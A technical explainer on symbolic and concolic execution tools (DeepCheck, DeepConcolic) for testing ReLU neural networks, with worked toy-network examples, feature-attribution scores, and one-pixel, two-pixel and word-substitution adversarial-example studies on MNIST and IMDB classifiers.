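# Symbolic and concolic execution tools for testing deep neural networks

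## How a ReLU network can be read as a program with branches

Symbolic execution and concolic testing are related methods for finding bugs in ordinary software. Each treats a run of a program as a path through its branches and works out which inputs would take that path. Researchers began applying both methods in 2018 to deep neural networks, the layered numerical functions used in image classifiers and many other systems. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang et al., 2018) presented a tool called DeepCheck, and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu et al., 2018) presented one called DeepConcolic.

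Symbolic execution's method for handling branches carries over exactly to neural networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common component, even though these networks contain no if-statements.

### The classifier

A feed-forward classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a label. Layers of units called neurons connect the input to the output. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, then sums the products and a constant called its bias. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

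Each neuron in a hidden layer, meaning any layer between input and output, computes a weighted sum u and outputs ReLU(u) = max(0, u). The neuron is on when u is positive, and its output is u. Otherwise it is off, and its output is zero. Without ReLU, each output would be a single weighted sum of the network's inputs, however many layers the network had.

The output layer has one neuron per label and no ReLU, and the network predicts the label with the largest value. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns these values into probabilities without changing their order. An analysis of the predicted label can therefore stop before softmax, as DeepCheck's does.

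### Symbolic execution of ordinary code

An ordinary test runs a program on one input and exercises one path. Symbolic execution, which goes back to the mid-1970s, runs the program on a symbol that stands for any input. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the engine keeps an expression for each variable and a path condition, which is the set of constraints an input must satisfy to reach the current point in the program. At a branch "if c", the run forks into two copies, one of which adds c to its path condition while the other adds "not c". An SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, then looks for an input that meets the condition.

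Take three lines of code, where x is a 32-bit integer:

```
if x > 10: y = x - 10
else:      y = 0
if y == 5: crash()
```

This program crashes for only one of about 4.3 billion values of x, so random testing will almost certainly miss the crash. Symbolic execution considers four combinations of branches. Two avoid the crash. A third requires x ≤ 10 and 0 = 5, which is impossible. The last requires x > 10 and x − 10 = 5, and the solver returns x = 15.

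Concolic (concrete and symbolic) testing finds the crashing input by alternating real runs with constraint solving. If the first run uses x = 3, it takes the else branch, sets y to 0 and skips the crash, and the engine records the conditions x ≤ 10 and 0 ≠ 5. Reversing the second condition gives a contradiction. Reversing the first gives x > 10, for which the solver might return x = 11. That run records x > 10 and x − 10 ≠ 5. Reversing the second of these conditions gives x = 15, which triggers the crash.

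To target a new path, the engine generally keeps the conditions before the chosen branch, negates the condition at that branch, and drops the later ones. A real run has just followed the original path, so the engine doesn't need a solver call to check that it is possible.

### From ReLU to if/else

The first two lines of that snippet compute max(0, x − 10), which is a ReLU neuron with one input, weight 1 and bias −10.

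Gopinath and colleagues translate a whole network this way. For each neuron, layer by layer, they write a loop that accumulates the weighted sum, followed by "if u > 0 return u, else 0". The result is an ordinary imperative program with the same output as the network on every input. The activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. It corresponds to the branch taken at every if, so it is the program's execution path.

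Once the pattern is known, every ReLU becomes either "copy u" or "write 0". What remains is weighted sums of weighted sums, and those simplify to one linear expression in the inputs. So along a single path each neuron's u has the form

B + C₁x₁ + C₂x₂ + … ,

with constants that depend only on the path. The path condition then consists of one inequality per ReLU: this expression is > 0 if the neuron is on, and ≤ 0 if it is off. (The DeepConcolic paper counts u = 0 as on and DeepCheck counts it as off. The neuron passes on zero either way.)

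This translation doesn't work for smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which have no branch to follow. Transformers apply softmax inside the network as well as at the end, and softmax needs exponentials, which these encodings can't express. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) run concolic tests on small Transformer classifiers by holding the arguments of the exponentials at their concrete values. Their symbolic version is therefore an approximation, and they re-run every candidate input on the original model.

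The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) challenges the whole analogy, arguing that because networks lack explicit control flow, the symbolic encoding is ambiguous and captures their behaviour only shallowly. For ReLU networks, "ambiguous" seems too strong, since the translated program computes the same function as the network. The criticism about shallowness has some merit. A programmer writes a branch to treat two cases differently, but nobody decided what a ReLU's two cases should mean. The output also doesn't jump when an input crosses between them, because the neuron's value is zero at the crossing point, so two neighbouring paths may not differ in any way that matters.

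### A network small enough to do by hand

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper that shares several authors with the DeepConcolic one, use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. All biases are zero. Call the neurons of the first hidden layer A1, A2 and A3, and those of the second B1, B2 and B3. The weighted sums in the first layer are

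- A1: 4x₁ + x₂
- A2: −2x₂
- A3: −x₁ + x₂

Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for what these neurons pass on after the ReLU. The second layer computes

- B1: 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃
- B2: 3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃
- B3: −a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃

Now run the network on the input (0, 1). The first layer gives 1, −2 and 1, so A1 and A3 are on and A2 is off. That makes a₂ zero, while a₁ and a₃ are just the expressions above. Substituting them into B1 gives 2(4x₁ + x₂) + (−x₁ + x₂), which is 7x₁ + 3x₂. The same step turns B2 into 17x₁ − 2x₂ and B3 into −13x₁ + 8x₂. At (0, 1) these come to 3, −2 and 8, so B1 and B3 are on and B2 is off. The whole path condition is:

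| Neuron | u along this path | Value at (0, 1) | State | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4x₁ + x₂ | 1 | on | 4x₁ + x₂ > 0 |
| A2 | −2x₂ | −2 | off | −2x₂ ≤ 0 |
| A3 | −x₁ + x₂ | 1 | on | −x₁ + x₂ > 0 |
| B1 | 7x₁ + 3x₂ | 3 | on | 7x₁ + 3x₂ > 0 |
| B2 | 17x₁ − 2x₂ | −2 | off | 17x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0 |
| B3 | −13x₁ + 8x₂ | 8 | on | −13x₁ + 8x₂ > 0 |

The six inequalities reduce to x₂ > 0 and −x₂/4 < x₁ ≤ 2x₂/17, which describe a thin wedge with its tip at the origin. The same formulas hold for every input in the wedge. At (0.1, 1), for instance, they give B1 = 3.7 and B3 = 6.7, which you can check by evaluating the network layer by layer.

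*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) formalizes the state of a run through the network as a matrix plus a path condition. Each layer multiplies the matrix by its weights, and each ReLU that is off sets one row to zero.

A concolic step works here as it did on the three lines of code. It keeps the conditions for A1, A2, A3 and B1, reverses the one for B2, and drops the one for B3. The input (0.3, 1) satisfies the new set, and running the network on it does switch B2 on, with a value of 3.1. Reversing the condition for B1 instead gives a set that no input can satisfy, because the conditions for A1, A2 and A3 force 7x₁ + 3x₂ to be at least 1.25x₂, which is positive.

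### One path is easy, all of them are not

The constraints along a single path are all linear, so finding an input that satisfies them, or the satisfying input nearest to a given image, is a linear program. Solvers can optimise a linear objective under linear constraints in polynomial time. The tools add their own constraints, such as requiring a certain neuron to switch on or the label to change, and if these are also linear, the problem is still a linear program.

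Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, each corresponding to a path through the program. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) gives 2ⁿ as the trivial bound. For thirty neurons, that is about a billion patterns. Sun and colleagues call it intractable to build a test suite that covers every pattern in networks of practical size.

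Far fewer than 2ⁿ patterns may occur. In the toy network, only 12 of the 64 patterns occupy any area of the plane. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that this is typical. They count activation regions, the sets of inputs that share a pattern, and prove that under mild assumptions on the random weights and biases, the average number per unit volume of input space is at most (T × neurons)ᵈ/d!, where d is the number of inputs and T is a constant. Depth doesn't enter the formula. They also trained small networks on handwritten digits and counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons, and training changed it little. For sixty neurons, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with roughly 10¹⁸ possible patterns.

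Exhaustive search is still infeasible despite the theorem's bound. The bound's exponent is the number of inputs, and a small greyscale digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound goes back to 2ⁿ. Every tool can therefore explore only a few of the paths.

### Close inputs, different labels, and who decides

The tools mostly search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that lie close to a correctly classified input but receive a different label from the network. Work in this area usually measures closeness with one of two distances. The L∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a small L∞ distance allows a change to every pixel, provided each change is slight. The L₀ distance is the number of coordinates that differ, so a small L₀ distance allows changes of any size to a few pixels.

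The toy network can show the difference. Its weights stop at the second hidden layer, so we can add an output layer that uses the value B1 passes on as the score for label 1 and the value B3 passes on as the score for label 2. At (0, 1) the scores are 3 and 8, so the network chooses label 2. For it to choose label 1, 7x₁ + 3x₂ must exceed −13x₁ + 8x₂, which simplifies to x₁ > x₂/4. But x₁ is never more than 2x₂/17 on the original path, so a solver would report that no input on that path changes the label.

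Solutions exist on the neighbouring path, where B2 is on. If only x₁ may change, it has to rise from 0 to just above 0.25, giving an L₀ distance of 1 and an L∞ distance just above 0.25. If both inputs may change, a point just past (0.2, 0.8) is enough, with an L₀ distance of 2 and an L∞ distance just above 0.2. The nearest adversarial example therefore depends on which distance is used.

L∞ is convenient for these tools because "no coordinate changes by more than q" is a pair of linear inequalities per coordinate, which can go straight into a linear program, unlike a bound on Euclidean distance. But none of these measures tracks what people see particularly well, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity.

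That matters because a test generator only produces inputs, and something still has to decide whether each output is right. The rule that decides is called the test oracle, and testers had trouble finding one long before neural networks. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that nearly four decades of progress in generating inputs, including dynamic symbolic execution, did not settle how to check the results. A crash shows that a program has failed, but a classifier gives some label to every input, and nothing in the arithmetic marks a label as wrong. There is also no specification to check against, because people train classifiers for tasks whose rules they can't write down. People could label each generated image, but that would cost too much.

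The tools therefore judge a generated test by the label of a nearby input. DeepConcolic's robustness oracle starts with a set of inputs that it assumes are classified correctly, such as the training data, and finds the one closest to each generated test. The test counts as valid only if the distance between the two is within some bound b. A valid test fails if the network gives the two inputs different labels.

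This oracle is automatic and takes little computation, but its reliability depends on the bound b. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues set b to 0.3 in L∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1, or to 100 pixels in L₀. A hundred pixels is about an eighth of a 784-pixel digit image, and some changes of that size would turn a 3 into a real 8. The oracle also cannot be used to judge inputs that are far from all the labelled ones.

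Another oracle is to run several independently trained networks on the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of error, although *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes that separate implementations can share the same mistake. DeepCheck, DeepConcolic and related tools mostly rely on closeness instead.

DeepCheck starts from one image and stays on that image's path. It ranks the pixels by their importance to the decision and looks for changes to one or two pixels that alter the label while every neuron keeps its state. DeepConcolic moves between paths, starting from a seed input and a list of internal behaviours to trigger, such as each hidden neuron switching on at least once. It generates new inputs until it has triggered as many of these behaviours as it can. After that, it applies the oracle to identify which of the inputs are adversarial examples.

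## DeepCheck: ranking input features by their effect on the decision

DeepCheck's first analysis ranks the pixels of an image by how strongly each one affects the score of the label the network chose. It takes one run of the translated program and no constraint solving. Gopinath and colleagues described it in their 2018 preprint. *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, a 2019 conference paper by Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, extended it to text.

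### Carrying coefficients through the run

DeepCheck builds each neuron's linear expression while the program runs. Beside its ordinary value, each neuron holds an array with one coefficient per input. Input number j starts with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, since it depends only on itself. Every later neuron applies its weights to the arrays as well as to the values:

```
val = 0;  coef = [0, 0, ..., 0]
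for each neuron j in the previous layer:
    val  = val  + w[j] * value[j]
    coef = coef + w[j] * coefs[j]
val = val + bias
if val > 0: pass on val and coef
else:       pass on 0 and an array of zeros
```

The last line matters most because it is where DeepCheck resets the array to zero when a neuron is off. Small changes to the input leave that neuron's output at zero, so the inputs don't affect later layers through it.

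For the input (0, 1), the first layer of the earlier toy network computes the arrays (4, 1) for A1, (0, −2) for A2 and (−1, 1) for A3. A2 is off, so its array becomes (0, 0). B3 has weights −1, 4 and 9, so its array is −1·(4, 1) + 4·(0, 0) + 9·(−1, 1) = (−13, 8). This represents −13x₁ + 8x₂, the same expression obtained by substitution by hand.

A closed formula gives the same number. Each route from an input to an output that passes only through neurons that are on contributes the product of its weights, and the input's coefficient in that output is the sum of these products. Two such routes lead from x₁ to B3, through A1 (4 × −1 = −4) and through A3 (−1 × 9 = −9), so the coefficient is −13. The biases form a separate constant term, which the conference paper's general formula includes and the preprint's leaves out. The ranking is the same either way because it uses only the coefficients.

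This takes more computation because each weight multiplies a whole array as well as a single number. The network in the MNIST study below has 784 inputs and 8,140 weights, so one run takes about 6.4 million multiplications instead of 8,140. A computer does that in well under a second.

### Three scores

DeepCheck takes the expression for the predicted label's score and ranks the inputs in one of three ways:

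- **co** is the coefficient itself, with its sign.
- **abs** is the absolute value of the coefficient.
- **coi** is the coefficient times the input's current value.

It sorts the inputs from the highest score to the lowest and calls a chosen top percentage "important". At (0, 1) the toy network chooses label 2, whose score is −13x₁ + 8x₂, and the three rankings disagree:

| Score | x₁ (value 0) | x₂ (value 1) | Ranked first |
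|---|---|---|---|
| co | −13 | 8 | x₂ |
| abs | 13 | 8 | x₁ |
| coi | 0 | 8 | x₂ |

Gopinath and colleagues recommend coi for explaining the decision on a single input, because it takes the input's values into account. They expect co to apply to every input that activates the same neurons. The abs score should identify the input features where a small change, up or down, changes the output score most, which makes it a natural guide for finding adversarial examples.

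The toy network shows this difference between abs and coi. Raising x₁ alone can change the label, as the earlier example showed, and abs ranks x₁ first. Changing x₂ alone never makes label 1 win. For positive x₂ the scores are 3x₂ and 8x₂, so label 2 stays ahead. It also stays ahead for negative x₂. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tabulates this network at (0, −1), where B1 is off and B3 is 8. But coi gives x₂ full credit and x₁ none, because it measures how much each input contributes to the score, and x₂ supplies the whole score of 8.

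*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to show the difference between ranking inputs by coefficient and ranking them by coefficient times input. In the example, your capital in ten years will be 1.05 times what you put into one investment plus 10 times what you put into another, and you have put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The next dollar should go into the second investment, because its coefficient is larger. But most of your money will have come from the first, which contributes $105,000 compared with $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, apparently by mistake.) Ancona and colleagues regard adversarial perturbation as similar to asking where the next dollar should go, and explanation as similar to asking where the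 money came from.

All three importance scores use only the predicted label's output, but a classifier's decision depends on the gap between that output and the others. A pixel that raised all ten outputs equally could top every ranking without affecting the label. Ranking pixels by their coefficients in the difference between the top two outputs would fix this, and DeepCheck already computes the necessary coefficients because its arrays reach every output neuron.

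### The study on handwritten digits

Both papers test the ranking on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network is fully connected, with 784 inputs followed by four layers of ten neurons, the last of which gives the ten scores. Gopinath and colleagues trained it on all 60,000 training images, and it reached 92% accuracy. In the conference paper, they acknowledge that this is low for MNIST and say that the simplicity of their networks makes them practical to analyse.

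The DeepCheck paper took ten training images, one per digit, coloured in the top 5%, 10% and 30% of pixels under each score (39, 78 and 235 pixels), and compared the results by eye. At 5% and 10%, all three scores mostly marked the middle of the image, where the digit is. The coi pixels followed the digit's outline most closely. At 30%, the marked pixels spread towards the edges. The paper concludes that the ranking helps to explain the network's decisions.

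The preprint also lists the highest-scoring pixels for an image of a 3, and these lists are more informative than the pictures. Pixel 742 ranks first under both co and abs, with a coefficient of about 1.14. Pixels are numbered from 0 at the top left, so this one is in the second row from the bottom, where MNIST images are nearly always blank. Training hardly adjusts the weights on an input that is nearly always zero, so the coefficient may depend heavily on the network's random initial weights. The top coi pixel, 434, is near the middle of the image and is the only pixel in both the co and coi lists, which have eleven entries each.

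Coi looks much better because it multiplies each pixel's value by its coefficient. Black background pixels have the value zero, so they score zero whatever the network has learned, and only the digit's pixels can score higher. Gopinath and colleagues concede that coi's success on MNIST "seems a little obvious" for this reason. It may also explain the spread at 30%. An MNIST digit typically has about 150 nonzero pixels, so the top 30%, which is 235 pixels, has to include background.

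They reply that coi also did best on text, where there is no black background. The text network classifies film reviews as positive or negative and represents each word as a vector of 30 numbers. DeepCheck scores each number and adds up the scores for each word. They report that coi was more consistent than co or abs at picking out the words worth attacking. But their table for text compares importance ranking with random choice of words, so readers can't check how much the results of the three scores differed.

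### The coefficient is a gradient

On a fixed path, an input's coefficient is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that input, as both papers say: the amount the score changes per unit change in the input. In the conference paper, Gopinath and colleagues add that any existing gradient-based method could pick out the important inputs, and that they use the coefficients because these are a "by-product" of the symbolic execution their attacks need anyway.

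All three scores existed before DeepCheck. The abs score is the saliency map, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013. The co score is the plain gradient, and coi is gradient times input, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016. Ancona and colleagues had already published the sum over routes. They also proved that on ReLU networks gradient times input gives the same scores as ε-LRP, which distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer. DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, also gives these scores if the ReLU network has no biases and the reference input is all zeros. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gets all 784 coefficients for one label in a single backward pass, which takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary run.

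Symbolic execution adds nothing to the ranking. It does supply the arrays for the hidden neurons and, from them, the path condition, which defines the region where the formula holds. For the toy network, the path condition guarantees that −13x₁ + 8x₂ holds throughout the wedge found earlier, whereas a gradient alone describes only the immediate surroundings of one point. DeepCheck uses the path condition when it searches for attacks but not when it ranks features.

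Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, use a solver to compute the explanation itself. They use gradients to choose a subset of first-layer neurons, then have an SMT solver find the smallest part of the input that keeps those neurons above a threshold when everything else is masked. On MNIST, ImageNet photographs and beer reviews, they report sparser regions and better scores than with gradients alone. Unlike a gradient, the solver can find a minimal set, but the set is minimal only for keeping the chosen neurons active, which isn't quite the same as keeping the label.

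Researchers have also replaced networks other than ReLU classifiers with a linear map for one input, without using symbolic execution. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) treats certain terms in the gradient computation as constants and obtains a matrix that reproduces the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on a given text, with a relative error of around one in a million. The ordinary gradient matrix does not reproduce that output.

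### Later tests of gradient times input

Because coi is gradient times input, later work on that method applies to DeepCheck directly.

One criticism of this ranking is that it depends on which input value is represented as zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes gradient times input as a one-step version of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the real one. Here the reference is the all-zero input, a choice that is easy to overlook. If we subtract 1 from x₁ before feeding it to the toy network and adjust the biases to compensate, the network makes exactly the same decisions. But x₁ is now −1 instead of 0, so its coi rises from 0 to 13 and it ranks above x₂. On MNIST, the ranking similarly depends on the convention that black is zero.

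Sarpong and Commey also state that the products add up to the output only if the model is linear, which is too strict. The toy network isn't linear, yet its coi scores add up to the output at every input where the gradient exists, because it has no biases. With biases, the sum leaves out the constant term.

A second criticism, more damaging to the MNIST pictures, is based on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes. An explanation that barely changes can't reveal much about what the network learned. A companion test trains the network on randomly shuffled labels. The coi score is vulnerable to this criticism because a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights.

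Experiments support this. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), gradient times input still produced a recognisable 3 for a network fitted to randomized MNIST data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) ran the shuffled-label test on MNIST using integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. The maps kept the structure of the image with the multiplication but looked random without it, as they should for a network that has learned nothing useful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) interprets the original experiments the same way, noting that the outline of a photographed bird stays visible throughout under gradient times input.

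Sarpong and Commey nonetheless mark gradient times input as passing the weight test, meaning that the scores change substantially. Both findings can be true, because random weights change the scores of the lit pixels but leave the dark pixels at zero, which preserves the outline. The outline matters more for DeepCheck, because its developers cite the outline's resemblance to the digit as evidence that the ranking explains the decision. An untrained network would probably have produced a similar picture.

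Ancona and colleagues had already warned against judging these maps by eye, because people favour explanations that match their expectations. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured how the score changed. On MNIST, the pixels that had the most effect when removed one at a time differed from those that had the most effect when about 20 or more were removed together, so even a measured ranking depends on how many pixels you intend to change.

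Gradient times input is still in use. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes it as a baseline on tabular data, alongside integrated gradients and other common methods. The choice between DeepCheck's coi and raw coefficient scores also still matters, because the two could rank the same features in very different orders. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) compared attributions for models that predict behaviour from brain scans. Gradient times input and integrated gradients correlated at 0.96 or higher, while the raw gradient's correlation with either was near zero or negative, reaching −0.35 in one case.

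*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends gradient maps for quick inspection and debugging, and says that finding out what a model relies on requires changing the input. DeepCheck does this in its second analysis, where it uses the ranking only to choose which pixels to try first.

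## DeepCheck: solving for one-pixel, two-pixel and word changes

DeepCheck's second analysis expresses the search for one- and two-pixel changes as constraints and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 either returns exact pixel values or shows that none exist on the path being analyzed.

### The constraint problem

Gopinath and colleagues pick t pixels of an image, treat their values X₁, …, Xₜ as unknowns, and leave every other pixel alone. They also pick a wrong label, w. The solver then looks for values that meet all of these conditions:

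- For each hidden neuron j, the sum Bⱼ + Cⱼ₁X₁ + … + CⱼₜXₜ is > 0 if the neuron was on for the original image, and ≤ 0 if it was off.
- The score of label w is higher than the score of every other label.
- Each Xᵢ lies between the lowest and highest values a pixel can take.

The C's are the coefficients that DeepCheck computed during the run. Bⱼ is a constant that combines the biases and the contribution of all the fixed pixels. The label scores have the same form, so every constraint is linear. DeepCheck limits only the number of pixels changed, so a chosen pixel can go from white to black.

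With one unknown, each constraint is an upper or lower bound on X₁. The MNIST network has thirty hidden neurons, nine rival labels and two ends to the pixel range, so there are at most 41 bounds. An attack exists if the highest lower bound is below the lowest upper bound, and a few lines of code could check that without a solver. Gopinath and colleagues found that an unsimplified path condition with one unknown can still strain an SMT solver because its expressions are so long. DeepCheck avoids this by computing the coefficients first.

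To apply the method to the toy network, we remove the ReLUs from its second layer and treat B1, B2 and B3 as the scores of labels 1, 2 and 3. This leaves A1, A2 and A3 as the only hidden neurons. At (0, 1) the scores are 3, −2 and 8, so the network predicts label 3. Inputs range from −1 to 1, and we fix x₂ at 1 and make x₁ the unknown. A1 stays on if 4x₁ + 1 > 0, and A3 stays on if −x₁ + 1 > 0. The sum for A2 doesn't involve x₁, so it adds no condition. The path therefore covers every x₁ above −0.25 and below 1, and along it the scores are 7x₁ + 3, 17x₁ − 2 and −13x₁ + 8.

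| x₁ (with x₂ = 1) | Winning label | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 3, −2, 8 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 5.1, 3.1, 4.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 8.25, 10.75, −1.75 |

A single activation pattern covers inputs with all three labels. With the same weights but ReLUs in the second layer, there was no attack on this path, because the three extra ReLUs divide the input space more finely and the path's region ends before the label changes. A network with few ReLUs is therefore a good place to look for same-path attacks, and DeepCheck's image network has only thirty.

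### One pixel at a time

Gopinath and colleagues ran the attack on the ten training images from the ranking study, one per digit. They tried all 784 pixels of each image and found 126 attackable ones. The table below shows how many pixels they tried, up to and including the first success, when scanning from the top left and when following the coi ranking (coefficient times pixel value). The last column counts the attackable pixels among the 78 with the highest coi scores.

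| Digit | Attackable pixels | Wrong label | Tries, scan order | Tries, coi order | Attackable pixels in coi's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 244 | 1 | 17 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 489 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 516 | 19 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 346 | 21 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 71 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 36 | 3 | 103 | 1 | 18 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 or 8 | 486 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 47 | 9 | 156 | 1 | 22 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 211 | 19 | 2 |
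| 9 | 3 | 4 | 240 | 13 | 2 |
| All | 126 | | 2,862 | 84 | 72 |

Scan order is a weak baseline because it starts in the blank rows at the top of the image. A random order would be fairer. With k attackable pixels among 784, it would reach the first one after 785/(k + 1) tries on average, or about 197 tries per image here. Scan order took 286 tries and coi took 8, so the coi ranking speeds up the search even compared with random order.

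The other two scores did much worse, at about 45 tries per image for co (the signed coefficient) and 77 for abs (its absolute value). This is surprising, since abs was supposed to be the natural guide to adversarial examples. The coi score probably did better because it is exactly the amount by which the predicted label's score falls if a pixel turns black and the path stays the same. Several attacks probably work by turning pixels black. The one on the 3, for instance, blacks out a single pixel, and the network then classifies the image as an 8. The abs score measures the effect per unit of change and ignores how much the pixel's value can change.

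This would also explain which attacks coi misses. Gopinath and colleagues claim that exploring the top 10% of pixels helps to generate all possible one-pixel attacks. In their table, this holds for only five of the ten images. Over all ten, the top 10% contains 72 of the 126 attackable pixels, and for the 7 it contains fewer than half. The top 30% contains only one more. Black pixels all have a coi score of zero, so coi can't pick out the ones that would change the label if brightened.

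### Two pixels

An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, too many for DeepCheck to try, so Gopinath and colleagues tried only the 741 pairs among the 39 pixels with the highest coi scores (the top 5%).

| Digit | Two-pixel attacks | Attacks using no pixel attackable alone | Wrong labels | Top-ranked pixels needed for a first attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 548 | 60 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 198 | 87 | 2, 3 | 2 |
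| 2 | 48 | 10 | 3 | 19 |
| 3 | 93 | 55 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 260 | 114 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 463 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 287 | 186 | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 651 | 75 | 8, 9 | 2 |
| 8 | 111 | 36 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 171 | 96 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 2,830 | 819 | | |

The total of 2,830 counts every pair containing a pixel that can change the label alone, since the other pixel can keep its value. The second pixel therefore adds only the 819 attacks that use no such pixel. The 3, for example, has one such pixel, which forms 38 pairs with the rest of the shortlist, and subtracting these from its 93 attacks leaves the 55 in the table. The conference paper's discussion calls the 819 "attackable pixels", but they are attacks on pairs of pixels.

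Even the 819 may not all be different pairs. The 6 also has only one pixel that is attackable alone, so at most 38 of its pairs can include that pixel. Yet subtracting the table's figures gives 101 attacks that do (287 − 186). The count must therefore include some pairs more than once, presumably once for each wrong label they can produce.

In seven of the ten images, the two top-ranked pixels form a successful pair. For five of those (0, 4, 5, 6 and 7), one of the two pixels works alone, so the one-pixel search would have succeeded just as quickly. Allowing a second pixel leads to an earlier first success for the 1, 3, 8 and 9. The search succeeds within the top two pixels instead of the top 13 for the 9, and within the top three instead of the top 21 for the 3. A second pixel doesn't help with the 2, whose first successful pair appears only at rank 19, the rank of its only attackable pixel.

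### Changing words in film reviews

The conference paper applies the same method to its film-review network, which takes the last 30 words of an IMDB review as input. The network has one convolutional layer of 64 filters, each spanning three consecutive words, followed by a single output score. Its accuracy is 76%.

A change to one number in a word's vector means nothing to a reader, so DeepCheck changes whole words:

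1. It ranks the words by importance.
2. It treats all the numbers of the top k words as unknowns and keeps the path condition.
3. It uses a linear programming solver to find values that flip the sentiment.
4. It replaces each solved vector with the nearest vector that belongs to a real word.
5. It runs the network on the new sentence to check that the label still changes.

Replacing the solved vectors with real words in step 4 can undo the attack. Gopinath and colleagues report that some solutions stopped working after this step, which they attribute to gaps between words in the vector space and changes in the activation pattern. The finished sentence may also not follow the original path, so these attacks, unlike the image attacks, aren't guaranteed to stay on it.

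In one negative review, DeepCheck replaced "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode", and the network then classified the review as positive. This attack is convincing because the new wording is at least as negative as the old. In a positive review that begins "good film i highly recommend", DeepCheck replaced "good" with "breakdown", "film" with "confronts" and "highly" with "terrific". Gopinath and colleagues admit that the opening becomes a bit nonsensical but argue that the review still reads as positive. A reader might reasonably doubt this, since one of the changes removed the word "good".

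They compared importance ranking with random choice of words on eleven reviews, counting how many words each method had to change:

| Review | True label | Network's label | Words changed, by importance | Words changed, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | positive | 4 | 26 |
| 2 | positive | positive | 13 | 27 |
| 3 | positive | positive | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | negative | negative | 6 | 24 |
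| 5 | positive | positive | 17 | 9 |
| 6 | positive | negative | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | negative | negative | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | negative | positive | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | positive | positive | 3 | 14 |
| 10 | positive | positive | 7 | 5 |
| 11 | negative | negative | 3 | 22 |

Importance ranking needed to change fewer words than random choice in seven reviews, and more in reviews 5, 6, 8 and 10. The network had misclassified reviews 1, 6 and 8 before any change, so flipping its answer moved it to the true label. Those three aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, which requires a correctly classified starting point. In the other eight reviews, importance ranking needed fewer changes six times and changed 7.5 words on average, compared with about 16 for random choice.

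So the ranking probably helps, but eleven reviews is a very small sample, and the closeness oracle is weaker here than for images. An image of a 3 still shows a 3 after one pixel changes, but replacing 13 or 17 of a review's 30 words may well change its sentiment, in which case a different answer from the network would be correct.

### What "no solution" proves

If the solver finds no solution, Gopinath and colleagues call the result "a proof of the robustness of the network" to changes in t input features. The proof covers only one image, the pixels treated as unknowns, and inputs that keep the original activation pattern.

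In the toy network, restricting the search to one pattern makes the solver miss a change that fools it. The input is again (0, 1) and the three scores are read directly from the second layer, but now x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ is the unknown. The path requires x₂ > 0, and on it the scores are 3x₂, −2x₂ and 8x₂. Label 3 always has the highest score, so the solver reports no solution. But at x₂ = −1 all three hidden neurons change state, the scores become −14, 12 and 8, and the label changes to 2. The solver misses this change because it lies on a different path.

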